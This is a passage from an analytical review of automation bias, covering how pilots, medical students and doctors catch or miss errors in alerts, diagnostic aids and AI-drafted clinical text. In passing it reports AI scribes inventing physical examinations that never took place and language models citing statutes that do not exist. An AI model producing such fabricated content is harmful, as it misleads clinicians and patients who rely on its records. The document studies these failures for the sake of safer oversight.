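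Converted to percentages, the results given earlier show that these students missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to report, against 3% for students without it, and followed about 65% of its wrong directions. The NASA report mistakenly gives the aided students "65% accuracy" on the unreported events, although its average number of misses implies 59%. The 65% may have been copied from the result for wrong directions.

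Individual students differed widely from these averages. Of the 39 aided students in this part of the analysis, nine followed all six wrong directions, another nine followed five, and one followed none. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to follow more of its wrong directions (a correlation of 0.66), as did those who thought it made them more accurate (0.59). They answered these questions at the end, so some may have formed these views afterwards to explain their behaviour.

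The gauges were on the same screen as the aid's messages, but students didn't necessarily look at them. The joystick task ran continuously in another quarter of the display and demanded the most attention. If a student did nothing, a gauge that entered its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds, so the contradicting evidence was visible only briefly.

A preference for acting when in doubt, whatever the source of the advice, could also explain why students followed wrong directions. The aid's directions always called for an action, while the gauges generally indicated that students should do nothing or do something else. Students may have preferred to act because pressing a button in a simulation had no real consequences. This can't explain the events they missed, because in those cases the aid gave no direction and the error was a failure to act.

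### Choosing between a computer and a gauge

Skitka tested these explanations with three sets of written scenarios. Students read about a conflict between a computer and traditional gauges, answered questions to confirm they understood it, and then made a series of choices. Each choice came with figures for how often the computer and the gauges were correct, from 50% to 90%. Nobody had to search for anything or divide their attention, so the scenarios measured little besides *r*.

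In the first, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft after a loud bang, with smoke in the air. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Most students turned off whichever engine the more reliable source indicated. When the two sources were equally reliable, the students showed no significant preference for either, and over all 18 choices they followed the computer almost exactly half the time. But individuals did lean one way or the other, and the two most common patterns were following the computer in 12 of the 18 choices and following the gauges in 12.

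The other two scenarios varied whether the computer or the gauges called for action. In one, 69 students imagined driving home when one of these sources indicated that the engine was about to be ruined. In the other, 61 students supervised a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. Students again showed no overall preference for the computer, but they favoured whichever source called for action. In the reactor scenario, they followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown, and the gauges in about 69% when the gauges did. This preference was stronger when an overheating reactor could harm people nearby. In the driving scenario, students were more willing to stop in a safe neighbourhood than in a dangerous one.

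Skitka treats this preference for action as a bias, because students sometimes acted on the less reliable source. Often they were probably right to. Suppose that an alarm is correct 80% of the time and a gauge 90% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that before consulting either one the reactor was as likely to be overheating as not. If the alarm sounds while the gauge shows nothing wrong, the chance that the reactor is overheating is

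**(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31**

The gauge is more likely to be right, but few people would leave a reactor running with a 31% chance that it was overheating. Overheating is much rarer than this starting assumption implies, so the real chance would be lower, but the students had no information about how rare it was. The right decision therefore depends on how harmful each mistake would be, as well as on which source is more reliable.

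Skitka concluded from the scenarios that people follow wrong directions mainly because they fail to check other sources, not because they check and then discount what they find. Written choices alone are weak evidence for this. The undergraduates had no deadline and saw both readings with a reliability percentage for each, which real cockpits don't display, so they may have reasoned much better than they would while flying.

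The simulator results strengthen this argument. Students in the simulator knew the gauges were always right and thought the aid's directions were correct only about 82% of the time. If they had noticed each conflict and applied the rule students used on paper, they would hardly ever have followed a wrong direction. They followed 65% of the wrong directions, so most of the time they probably hadn't registered what the gauges showed.

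Personality tests were little help in identifying who is at risk. In each scenario, a different trait was weakly correlated with following the computer: closed-mindedness, then intolerance of ambiguity, then a preference for order. The researchers tested about ten traits per scenario, so some of these correlations may be due to chance.

### Ice on the wing or the tail

In experiments on icing, pilots could check a system's advice against how the aircraft felt to fly. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane can both cause a loss of lift, but they call for nearly opposite recoveries, so a system that confuses the two gives dangerous advice. The aircraft's handling gives the pilot a clue to where the ice is.

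Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a "status" display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a "command" display that also recommended a response. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, both displays considerably increased the number of correct responses when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, mainly because they followed the display although the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Inaccurate information harmed performance more with the command display than with the status display.

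This last finding appeals to designers because it suggests that a machine should describe the situation and leave the decision to a person. The FDA's preference for software that offers options instead of a directive follows a similar logic. But McGuirl and Sarter (2006) did not replicate the difference between status and command displays in a larger icing experiment, in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. They mainly studied the effect of showing pilots how confident the system was in each case, which helped.

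Other experiments also produced conflicting results. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 study of military command decisions by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in which wrong advice did the most harm when the aid gave one specific recommendation. They also cite a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which operators spent more time cross-checking an aid that would carry out the repair itself unless they vetoed it. The operators may have checked more because the aid set aside a fixed interval for them to object. In their own work with the simulated life-support system, Manzey and colleagues found automation bias at every degree of automation.

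The evidence that wrong advice can be worse than no advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that a particular form of advice prevents this. Sarter and Schroeder compared the displays with only nine pilots in each group, so chance could easily have affected the result.

### Looking without seeing

Unlike the experiments described so far, the life-support simulation recorded exactly what people looked at before they followed the machine. Of the 42 students, 18 followed the machine's wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every necessary reading.

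A 2008 conference paper by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch gives almost the same result. About 43% of participants missed the first wrong diagnosis, and roughly half of these had opened all the necessary readings. Since 18 out of 42 is also 43%, the two publications probably describe the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

These numbers limit how well noticing and resolving could have worked. Of the 42 students, 24 did not follow the wrong diagnosis. Even if all 24 were among the 35 who opened every necessary reading, as instructed, the other 11 still got the answer wrong. So with *a* and *s* both fixed at 1, *n* × *r* was at most 24/35, or about 0.69, in this experiment.

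These students may have noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid, or they may have opened the readings without taking in what they meant, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". A person who notices a contradiction and thinks it over should spend longer checking than a person for whom everything seems to fit. The time participants spent on their checks suggested the second explanation, inattention.

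In their follow-up, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how much experience people had with the aid before it failed. In their journal account of this line of work, Manzey and colleagues conclude that people can make the same error in three ways. Some check incompletely, some see the contradictory reading and discount it, and others open the reading but don't pay enough attention to notice that it contradicts the aid. The last group doesn't fit the distinction between weak and strong automation bias, because they consulted the evidence without realizing what it meant. It is also hard to call them negligent when a log of their clicks would show a complete check.

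However, "inattention" may be too simple a label. Each reading soon disappeared, so participants had to remember one value while opening the next, and they also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute. To notice that a tank level contradicted a diagnosis, they had to know what the level should be if the diagnosis were correct, and none of them had used the simulation before the study. Some may have looked attentively at a reading without realizing that it contradicted the diagnosis, in which case better training would help more than telling them to concentrate.

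Professional crews can make a related mistake. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into mountains near Strasbourg. According to an account that Mosier quotes, the pilots probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where the same setting, "-33", meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The autopilot followed its settings, so this wasn't a case of false advice. But the cockpit set-up for the two descents looked very similar, and the crew apparently didn't notice the difference.

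Mosier argues that cockpit designers have made this kind of error more likely by presenting information as pictures and colours that pilots can read at a glance. A pilot can quickly see that a needle is in the red, but checking that several displays are consistent with one another often takes longer, because the pilot has to know which mode each system is in and what each number means in that mode. Designers also tend to display only what they consider necessary, so the data that would reveal a contradiction may be several menus away. In our terms, a cleaner display can reduce both *s* and *n*.

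### Old simulators and rare failures

Most of these displays are now decades old. The fire experiment, for example, imitated an airliner that entered service in 1989. Newer cockpits have better alerting systems, which should make false fire warnings rarer but may not make them easier to catch. The older displays kept the computer's message separate from the gauges, so pilots could compare the two. A display that merges several sensors into one picture may leave the pilot with less to check it against.

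In a newer experiment of this type, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026, *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*) studied how people rely on an imperfect warning system while trying to keep simulated drones from colliding. A drone operator can't hear an engine or feel the controls, so would lack the cues that contradicted the icing displays.

Failures were far more common than in real work, as in most experiments with planted errors, and this probably raised the catch rate. The pilots in the fire experiment met several failures in a short flight, while an airline pilot may never see a false fire warning in a career. But when false warnings are rare, it is more reasonable to believe any given warning. If 999 fire warnings in 1,000 are genuine, a pilot who always shuts down the engine will be right 999 times while having a catch rate of zero.

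Simulators may also distort behaviour because airline pilots use them largely to rehearse emergencies. In training, a fire message normally means that the instructor wants to see the fire drill, and nobody had ever rewarded the pilots for doubting it. Some of the pilots in the 1998 experiment may have responded as they would in training. That would make the result a worse guide to how they behave on real flights, but it would also mean that their training had taught them to skip the check.

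## Clinicians who accept or override computer alerts

Doctors often override computer warnings, unlike the pilots in the fire experiment, who all followed a false one. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software compares the order with the patient's record and displays an alert if it finds a problem such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Override rates for drug interaction alerts have stayed high for 20 years, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), a study of a hospital where doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

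Doctors may be easier to mislead than these numbers suggest, because an alert checks an order the doctor has already written. The doctor therefore has an opinion before seeing the alert, whereas the pilots had no view about the engine until the message appeared. Doctors who override an alert may be confident in their own orders without having assessed the warning. Override records also omit every dangerous order that triggered no alert.

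### Why a high override rate proves little

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's software produces 1,000 alerts, of which 800 are false alarms and 200 point to real problems. One doctor dismisses nine alerts in ten without reading them. Another reads every alert and overrides all the false alarms but also, wrongly, half of the correct alerts.

| | Dismisses without reading | Reads every alert |
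|---|---|---|
| False alarms overridden | 720 of 800 | 800 of 800 |
| Correct alerts overridden | 180 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that are appropriate | 80% | 89% |
| Real problems acted on | 20 | 100 |

Both doctors have the same override rate, and their shares of appropriate overrides differ by only nine percentage points because most of the alerts were false alarms. Yet the second doctor acts on five times as many real problems. To detect this difference, reviewers would have to judge accepted alerts as well as overridden ones, then calculate separate override rates for correct and false alerts.

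The studies in Poly and colleagues' review mostly judged only the alerts that doctors overrode. In 2002, Oppenheim and colleagues also judged the accepted ones, in a study of dose alerts for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 68% of all the alerts and 48% of the correct ones. About 39% of the alerts were false, so doctors must have overridden nearly all of those. They could evidently tell correct alerts from false ones much of the time, but they still overrode almost half of the correct ones.

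### Who decides that an override was right

Karen Nanji and colleagues carried out two of the largest studies of whether overrides are appropriate. In the first, published in 2014, outpatient clinicians in the Boston area overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, according to HealthExec's *Study*. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* reported that 53% of these overrides were clinically appropriate. Clinicians therefore inappropriately overrode roughly 39,000 alerts, a quarter of the total. In the second study, set in a hospital, doctors overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 60% of overrides were appropriate. For alerts that suggested a change because of poor kidney function, only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*.

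The judges in such studies are usually pharmacists, sometimes joined by physicians or nurses. They draw up criteria for each type of alert from guidelines and clinical experience, then read the patient's chart and any reason the prescriber gave. They tend to agree with each other. Poly and colleagues report kappa values between 0.79 and 0.97. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1.

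Two people who apply the same criteria can agree almost perfectly even when another team's criteria would give a different answer. Poly and colleagues list two studies of drug interaction alerts outside hospital wards. Both studies cover 2009 to 2011 and share several authors, and doctors overrode about 60% of the alerts in each. In Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study, a panel of physicians, pharmacists and nurses judged 12% of the overrides appropriate. Pharmacists judged 68% appropriate in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, by Slight and colleagues (2013). The two studies may have looked at different drug pairs, but the gap is so wide that the choice of criteria probably matters a lot.

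The criteria can also be lenient. Doctors most often explain an override with "will monitor", and reviewers generally accept this where monitoring would make the drug safe. Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed the doctors knew of the potential harm or had monitored the patient. Some overrides therefore count as appropriate even though the doctor may not have done the monitoring.

The share of overrides judged appropriate can rise because a hospital's alerts get worse. Poly and colleagues list two studies of intensive care at the same hospital, in which reviewers judged 27% of overrides of kidney-related alerts appropriate in 2009–11 and 87.5% in 2016–17. Between the two studies, the hospital replaced its own software, which it had spent years refining, with a commercial product that produced many unimportant alerts about electrolytes such as potassium. Doctors were right to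 dismiss these, so the higher figure doesn't mean they had become better at spotting the software's mistakes.

In the later study, doctors overrode 88.5% of alerts, and reviewers judged 82% of the overrides they examined appropriate. Harmful drug reactions, including ones that may have had another cause, followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides are probably more dangerous, but the sixfold difference may be exaggerated. Most alerts concerned drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Reviewers considered the patient's earlier heart trace when they judged an override, and an abnormal trace afterwards counted as harm. A patient whose trace was abnormal from the start could therefore easily be counted as having both an inappropriate override and a harmful reaction.

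Such comparisons also rest on few events. The earlier intensive care study covered more than 47,000 overrides but found only seven harmful reactions in its sample, according to a US government health agency's summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017).

### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see too many unimportant alerts may start to dismiss important ones, which researchers call alert fatigue. Poly and colleagues attribute it to alerts that take up time and gradually desensitise doctors. It is hard to say how many overrides alert fatigue explains, because doctors also have good reasons to override. Often they already know the information in the alert. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (2015) cites a study in which doctors overrode 91.5% of alerts and were already aware of 82%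 of the interactions.

Doctors also rely on the patient's history. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that the odds of a clinician accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had received the drug before. This is sensible, since a patient who has tolerated a combination will probably tolerate it again, but it can fail. Poly and colleagues describe a patient with a recorded reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin. The doctor overrode the alert because the patient had previously taken the drug without trouble, and the patient developed a rash.

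The reasons doctors enter for overriding an alert rarely show whether they thought about it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covers about 4.2 million overrides in two Saudi hospitals. Doctors selected no reason for 38% of them, and for another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that a doctor overrode the alert. Doctors typed their own explanation in 13,461 cases, and 68% of these entries were meaningless, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh".

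To override an alert, doctors at the hospital in the 2015 study had to get that day's password from a pharmacist, who explained why the drug combination was dangerous. They still overrode 65% of the alerts, within the 49% to 96% range reported in earlier studies. A high override rate can therefore come from informed disagreement as well as from habit.

In both alert fatigue and automation bias, people rely on their general impression of the machine instead of looking at the case at hand, which leads them to reject its advice in the first and accept it in the second. The same doctor can dismiss a correct allergy warning out of habit and, an hour later, assume that an order is safe because no warning appeared.

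### Dangerous orders without an alert

Researchers can plant errors to see how people handle dangerous orders when no alert appears. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine simulated patients. For each patient, the students received a short history and a list of three or eight drugs to enter, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

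Each student worked through three patients with no alerts and three with a correct alert about the dangerous drug. For the other three, the system missed the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. A standard drug reference, one click away, had the information needed to settle every case. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that students "should always double check" with the reference. They also told them to follow the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

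| | No alerts | Correct alert | Missed error plus false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Students caught it | 50.9% | 91.7% | 22.2% |
| Students left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The correct alerts were very useful, so the experiment is not an argument against having them. But when the system missed the dangerous drug, the share of errors students caught fell from 51% to 22%, well below what they managed with no alerts. The length of the list made little difference. Even with only three drugs to check, students missed 79% of the dangerous ones that the system had missed.

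Students obeyed 64% of the false alerts. They rejected the other 36%, but only 8% of the correct ones, so they could distinguish between the two to some extent. About 82% of their overrides were appropriate, almost exactly the same share as in the intensive care study, even though the students overrode only about 22% of alerts and the doctors in that study overrode 88.5%. A hospital that tracked only the share of appropriate overrides could not tell that its prescribers were obeying most of the false alerts.

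Doctors in real hospitals override far more alerts, perhaps because the orders are their own. The students were entering someone else's list, so dropping a drug didn't mean admitting a mistake. Leaving a drug out may also have felt like the cautious choice, although patients can be harmed by going without a medicine they need.

The results also show how good an alert system has to be before it helps. Let *d* be the share of dangerous orders that it flags. If students miss 8.3% of the flagged orders and 77.8% of the rest, the overall share they miss is

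**0.083d + 0.778(1 − d)**

When *d* exceeds about 0.41, this is lower than the 49.1% they missed without alerts. In an older test, pharmacy programs flagged between 44% and 88% of 16 important drug interactions. By this calculation, the worst program would have reduced missed errors from about 49% to 47%, and the best would have reduced them to about 17%. The calculation ignores false alerts and assumes that people behave the same way whatever *d* is. If they check less when the software is better, the benefit will be smaller.

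The experiment could exaggerate the harm from a missing alert because whenever the system missed the dangerous drug, it also produced a false alert about another drug for the same patient. Every list contained exactly one real error, and students may have noticed this after a few patients. A student who believed the false alert could then have assumed they had found the error and stopped looking. Some of the fall from 51% to 22% may therefore be due to the false alert. Finding out how much would require an experiment in which the system missed the error without raising a false alert.

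Half the alerts in the experiment were false, although the students had heard that the system was highly accurate. Only 6% of the students had any training in electronic prescribing, and even without alerts they missed about half of the errors, so experienced prescribers would probably do better. On the other hand, the students had no other patients waiting and no deadline. Lyell and colleagues interrupted some of the tasks with a dose calculation, which had no detectable effect on automation bias, but one brief interruption is much less disruptive than a busy ward.

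### What the students looked up

The prescribing software also recorded which pages of the drug reference each student opened. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed these records in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, excluding the interrupted tasks. The next table compares the patients for whom there were no alerts with those for whom the system missed the dangerous drug.

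| | No alerts | System missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Students opened the page on the dangerous drug | 47.1% | 15.4% |
| Caught the error after opening it | 64.6% | 54.1% |
| Caught the error without opening it | 42.5% | 17.2% |

The first row, *s*, is how often students opened the right page. It fell by two thirds when they had an alert system, even though they had instructions to check every time. Students caught 23% of the errors with alerts, compared with 53% without them, and fewer lookups explain less than half of that decline. If the students had opened the right page as often as they did without alerts, and otherwise performed as in the right-hand column, they would have caught about 35% of the errors (0.471 × 0.541 + 0.529 × 0.172). By this estimate, the missing lookups account for around 12 of the 30 percentage points lost.

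Much of the rest comes from the bottom row. Without alerts, students who never opened the page still recognised the danger 42.5% of the time, presumably from what they learned at medical school. With an alert system that missed the error, that figure fell to 17.2%. Their knowledge can't have changed between one patient and the next, so they were probably applying it less. If so, making a reference easier to open would not fully solve the problem. The split is approximate because students chose when to look something up, and those who opened a page may already have been suspicious.

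Alerts also influenced which drugs students looked up. Students opened the page on the safe drug in 49% of the cases where the system had falsely warned against it, about three times as often as they opened the page on the dangerous drug it had missed. Of those who opened the page on the safe drug, 46% still followed the false alert, compared with 83% of those who didn't open it.

These students resemble the participants in the Berlin life-support experiment who opened every necessary reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Lyell and colleagues found some evidence of inattention. Students who made errors spent a smaller share of their time reading the reference, and in a separate analysis, students who missed dangerous drugs put less mental effort into the task. But students who obeyed false alerts put in as much effort as those who rejected them. Some of them may have read the reference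 carefully but trusted the alert more.

### Mammograms and heart traces

Professionals also miss more problems when a computer fails to point them out than when they work without one. Software for computer-aided detection marks places on a mammogram that show signs of possible cancer. In a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues, readers who saw the marks detected 21% of the cancers that the software had left unmarked, while readers without the software detected 46% of the same cancers. The unmarked cancers were probably hard to see, which would explain why even unaided readers found fewer than half.

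Looking less closely at an unmarked area can be rational. Suppose the software marks 80% of cancers and leaves 90% of healthy areas unmarked. The odds of cancer in an unmarked area are then about 22% of what they were before the software checked it (0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22). A reader who takes this into account will miss more of the unmarked cancers but may raise fewer false alarms. This may still be a bad trade, since a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary second look.

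Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) note in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine indicates that a case is normal. This fits both the mammogram result and the prescribing experiment. They also cite a 2003 paper by Tsai and colleagues as an example of clinicians accepting a computer's guidance and no longer looking for confirmation. That paper concerns electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. ECG machines have long printed a suggested interpretation along with the trace.

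Bogun and colleagues (2004) examined what happened after ECG software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or thin the blood. Clinicians therefore caught about 75% of the errors, which the software made in real use rather than in an experiment with planted errors.

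The clinicians' rate of 75% is far better than that of the students, who rejected 36% of false alerts. The clinicians had the advantage of seeing the trace and the computer's reading together, without having to open another source, and many of them had probably seen hundreds of traces. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so the 75% doesn't show how often clinicians notice an abnormal rhythm that the software has called normal.

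### Learning from patients' outcomes

Doctors can check a single case against a trace or a drug reference, but to learn from their patients' outcomes that a machine is unreliable, they have to notice a pattern over many cases. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors notice such a pattern in two online experiments with 223 doctors in total. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. The doctors read that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. They decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because both groups had the same chances of recovery.

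In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The 105 doctors gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the doctors' average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the less sensitive group. The average doctor left about 13 of the 30 patients in the less sensitive group untreated, and the drug would have cured six or seven of them.

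In the second experiment the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors gave it to 78% of the highly sensitive group and 37% of the less sensitive group. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero. In both experiments, the ratings for the highly sensitive group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some doctors may have remembered how often treated patients got better without comparing them with untreated ones.

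The mistake about the labels is easier to excuse than the mistake about the drug. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, the two recovery rates could easily differ by 15 percentage points by chance, so a doctor who began by trusting the AI had limited evidence against it. In the second experiment, the average doctor saw about 34 treated and 26 untreated patients. If the drug had been nearly as effective as the doctors thought, recovery rates would have differed by around 50 points, a difference large enough to notice easily.

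It is unclear how much of this was due to trust in AI specifically. No group of doctors saw the same patients without labels, or with labels from a human specialist. In earlier experiments, the same researchers did not describe the classification as the work of an AI, and members of the public made the same mistakes. In the first experiment with doctors, how often they gave the drug did not vary significantly with their general attitude to AI or with how reliable they thought this one was. The doctors may have followed the labels as they would any official-looking classification.

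Vinas and colleagues also did not tell the doctors whether anyone had validated the AI, and gave them no medical histories to compare with its labels. They recruited the doctors through a paid survey platform and relied on what the participants said about their profession. Doctors in a clinic know much more about each patient, but they rarely learn the outcome within seconds, and few see 60 patients with the same disease in a row.

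## Doctors and other experts checking AI-written text

With a drug alert, the doctor has one claim to check, but a page of AI-written text contains dozens, and the reader can't tell from the page which are wrong. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI-written medical notes, cites a 2025 study in which 50 doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences from such notes and found invented content in 1.47%. If inventions fell on sentences at random, a 20-sentence note would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁰ = 0.26). The chance is lower if inventions cluster in a few notes.

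Suppose an error leads to an hour of lost time and a check catches 70% of errors. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of error, the earlier rule for when a check is worth making justifies spending up to 37 seconds per sentence, or about 12 minutes on the note. *For the record*, a 2026 review of speech-based documentation tools, found that clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note. They presumably spent some of that time on style.

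One text can also contain several errors, so the share of errors a reader catches is higher than the share of texts the reader fully corrects. If each note has three errors and the doctor has a two in three chance of catching each error, only about 30% of the notes end up free of errors.

### Fluent errors and missing facts

Clumsy writing is often a sign of errors, but current AI systems seldom write clumsily. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), researchers had language models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. None of the models wrote a logically sound judgment, and some cited statutes that don't exist, yet the expert jury's first impression was that the judgments were legally valid. The jurors later found the faults, but they were marking an exam and had good reason to keep looking.

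Errors in older dictation software were probably easier to spot, since a misheard word often makes no sense in context. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. None of the experiments described below on fluent AI text found a catch rate that high across a range of errors.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that two of three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, invented physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. The doctor who took the call knows that nobody examined the patient, but a colleague who reads the note a month later has no reason to doubt it.

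Omissions are harder to catch, because a note that leaves out an allergy looks just like the note of a patient who has none. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that the only way to find an omission in AI-drafted legal work is to redo the tool's work. That may be too strong for a short source, such as a patient's three-line message, which a doctor can reread in seconds, but it is about right for an hour-long consultation or a body of case law. Omissions are also common, making up 54% to 86% of all errors in three audits of AI-written visit notes that Fox and colleagues cite.

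### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

Qazi and colleagues tested fairly directly whether trained experts catch an AI's mistakes when they can consult other sources. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o and conventional diagnostic resources. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

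Doctors who received unaltered advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors who received some altered advice. Three other doctors graded their diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received which advice, and the scores averaged 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second.

The 76.1% mixes three altered cases with three unaltered ones. One can infer a figure for the altered cases by assuming that doctors in the second group did as well as the first group on the cases where their advice was sound:

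**(90.5 + x) / 2 = 76.1, so x ≈ 62**

On this inference, doctors still diagnosed about 62% of the altered cases correctly. The researchers' statistical adjustment widens the gap between the groups from 14.4 to 18.3 percentage points, which would lower this estimate to about 54%.

About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the other 30% never saw a recommendation and did as well as the first group, the doctors who did consult it must have diagnosed only about 49% of the altered cases correctly. This estimate is rougher than the 62%, because a doctor who consulted the AI on one case may have ignored it on the next. But it is closer to a catch rate, because it is meant to leave out doctors who never saw the errors.

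Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source harms reasoning, so the trial doesn't isolate a bias toward machines. They are right about the design, because a confident referral letter from a colleague might mislead a doctor just as easily. To test for such a bias, the researchers would need another group of doctors who received the same wrong recommendations under a human specialist's name. If those doctors did as badly, the cause would be ordinary suggestibility. The experiment in which doctors followed meaningless AI labels also lacked this comparison.

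The trial had no group of doctors working without recommendations, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none. The doctors in the comparison group had correct advice, which probably helped them, so some of the gap between the groups may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

Neither gap in the design changes the catch rate, because the rate doesn't depend on why the doctors missed the errors. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy. If doctors trust machines in particular too much, teaching them about AI might help, although these doctors had already had 20 hours of such teaching. If they are suggestible in general, the remedy has to make them reason about the case before or while they read the advice.

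The trial probably overstates how well doctors catch errors. Half of the recommendations in the altered group contained planted errors, again a far higher rate than in real work, and doctors had more than 12 minutes per case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 follow-up with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, found that cues about the advice's likely accuracy raised reasoning scores by 7.6 points.

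### Replies that doctors approve

A doctor who reviews an AI-drafted message starts from finished text and can send it with a click. In a 2025 study, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to each review 18 AI-drafted replies to invented patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency, as a stomach bug.

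Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reported that each of the four errors in the AI drafts was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

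Between 35% and 45% of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four doctors per draft must have edited it but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as evidence of checking would count these doctors as having checked the draft, even though they missed the error.

### Why low use doesn't prove careful checking

Hospital records show that clinicians do not use most AI-drafted replies to patients, which could look like evidence of strict quality control. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts they received between October 2023 and August 2024. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists other live trials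 of GPT-4 with usage rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20%.

Clinicians have many reasons to ignore a draft that are unrelated to its accuracy. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, and doctors there preferred shorter drafts. In one trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians mentioned accuracy but also complained about tone and relevance.

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 replies, 50 of which contain an error, and doctors use 200 of them, choosing by tone and length. About 40 of the 50 errors are in the drafts they don't use, so the clinic seems to have stopped 80% of the AI's errors, although nobody has checked a single fact. The drafts they use contain about ten errors. If doctors catch a third of those, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment, about seven patients get a wrong reply. That is 3.3% of the replies that began as AI drafts, the same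 percentage as if doctors had used every draft.

There is some evidence that clinicians do read the drafts. In one trial in Hu and colleagues' review, doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading messages and took no less time to reply. In examples from that trial, doctors kept the AI's pleasantries and rewrote the substance. In another trial, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts as written or with few changes.

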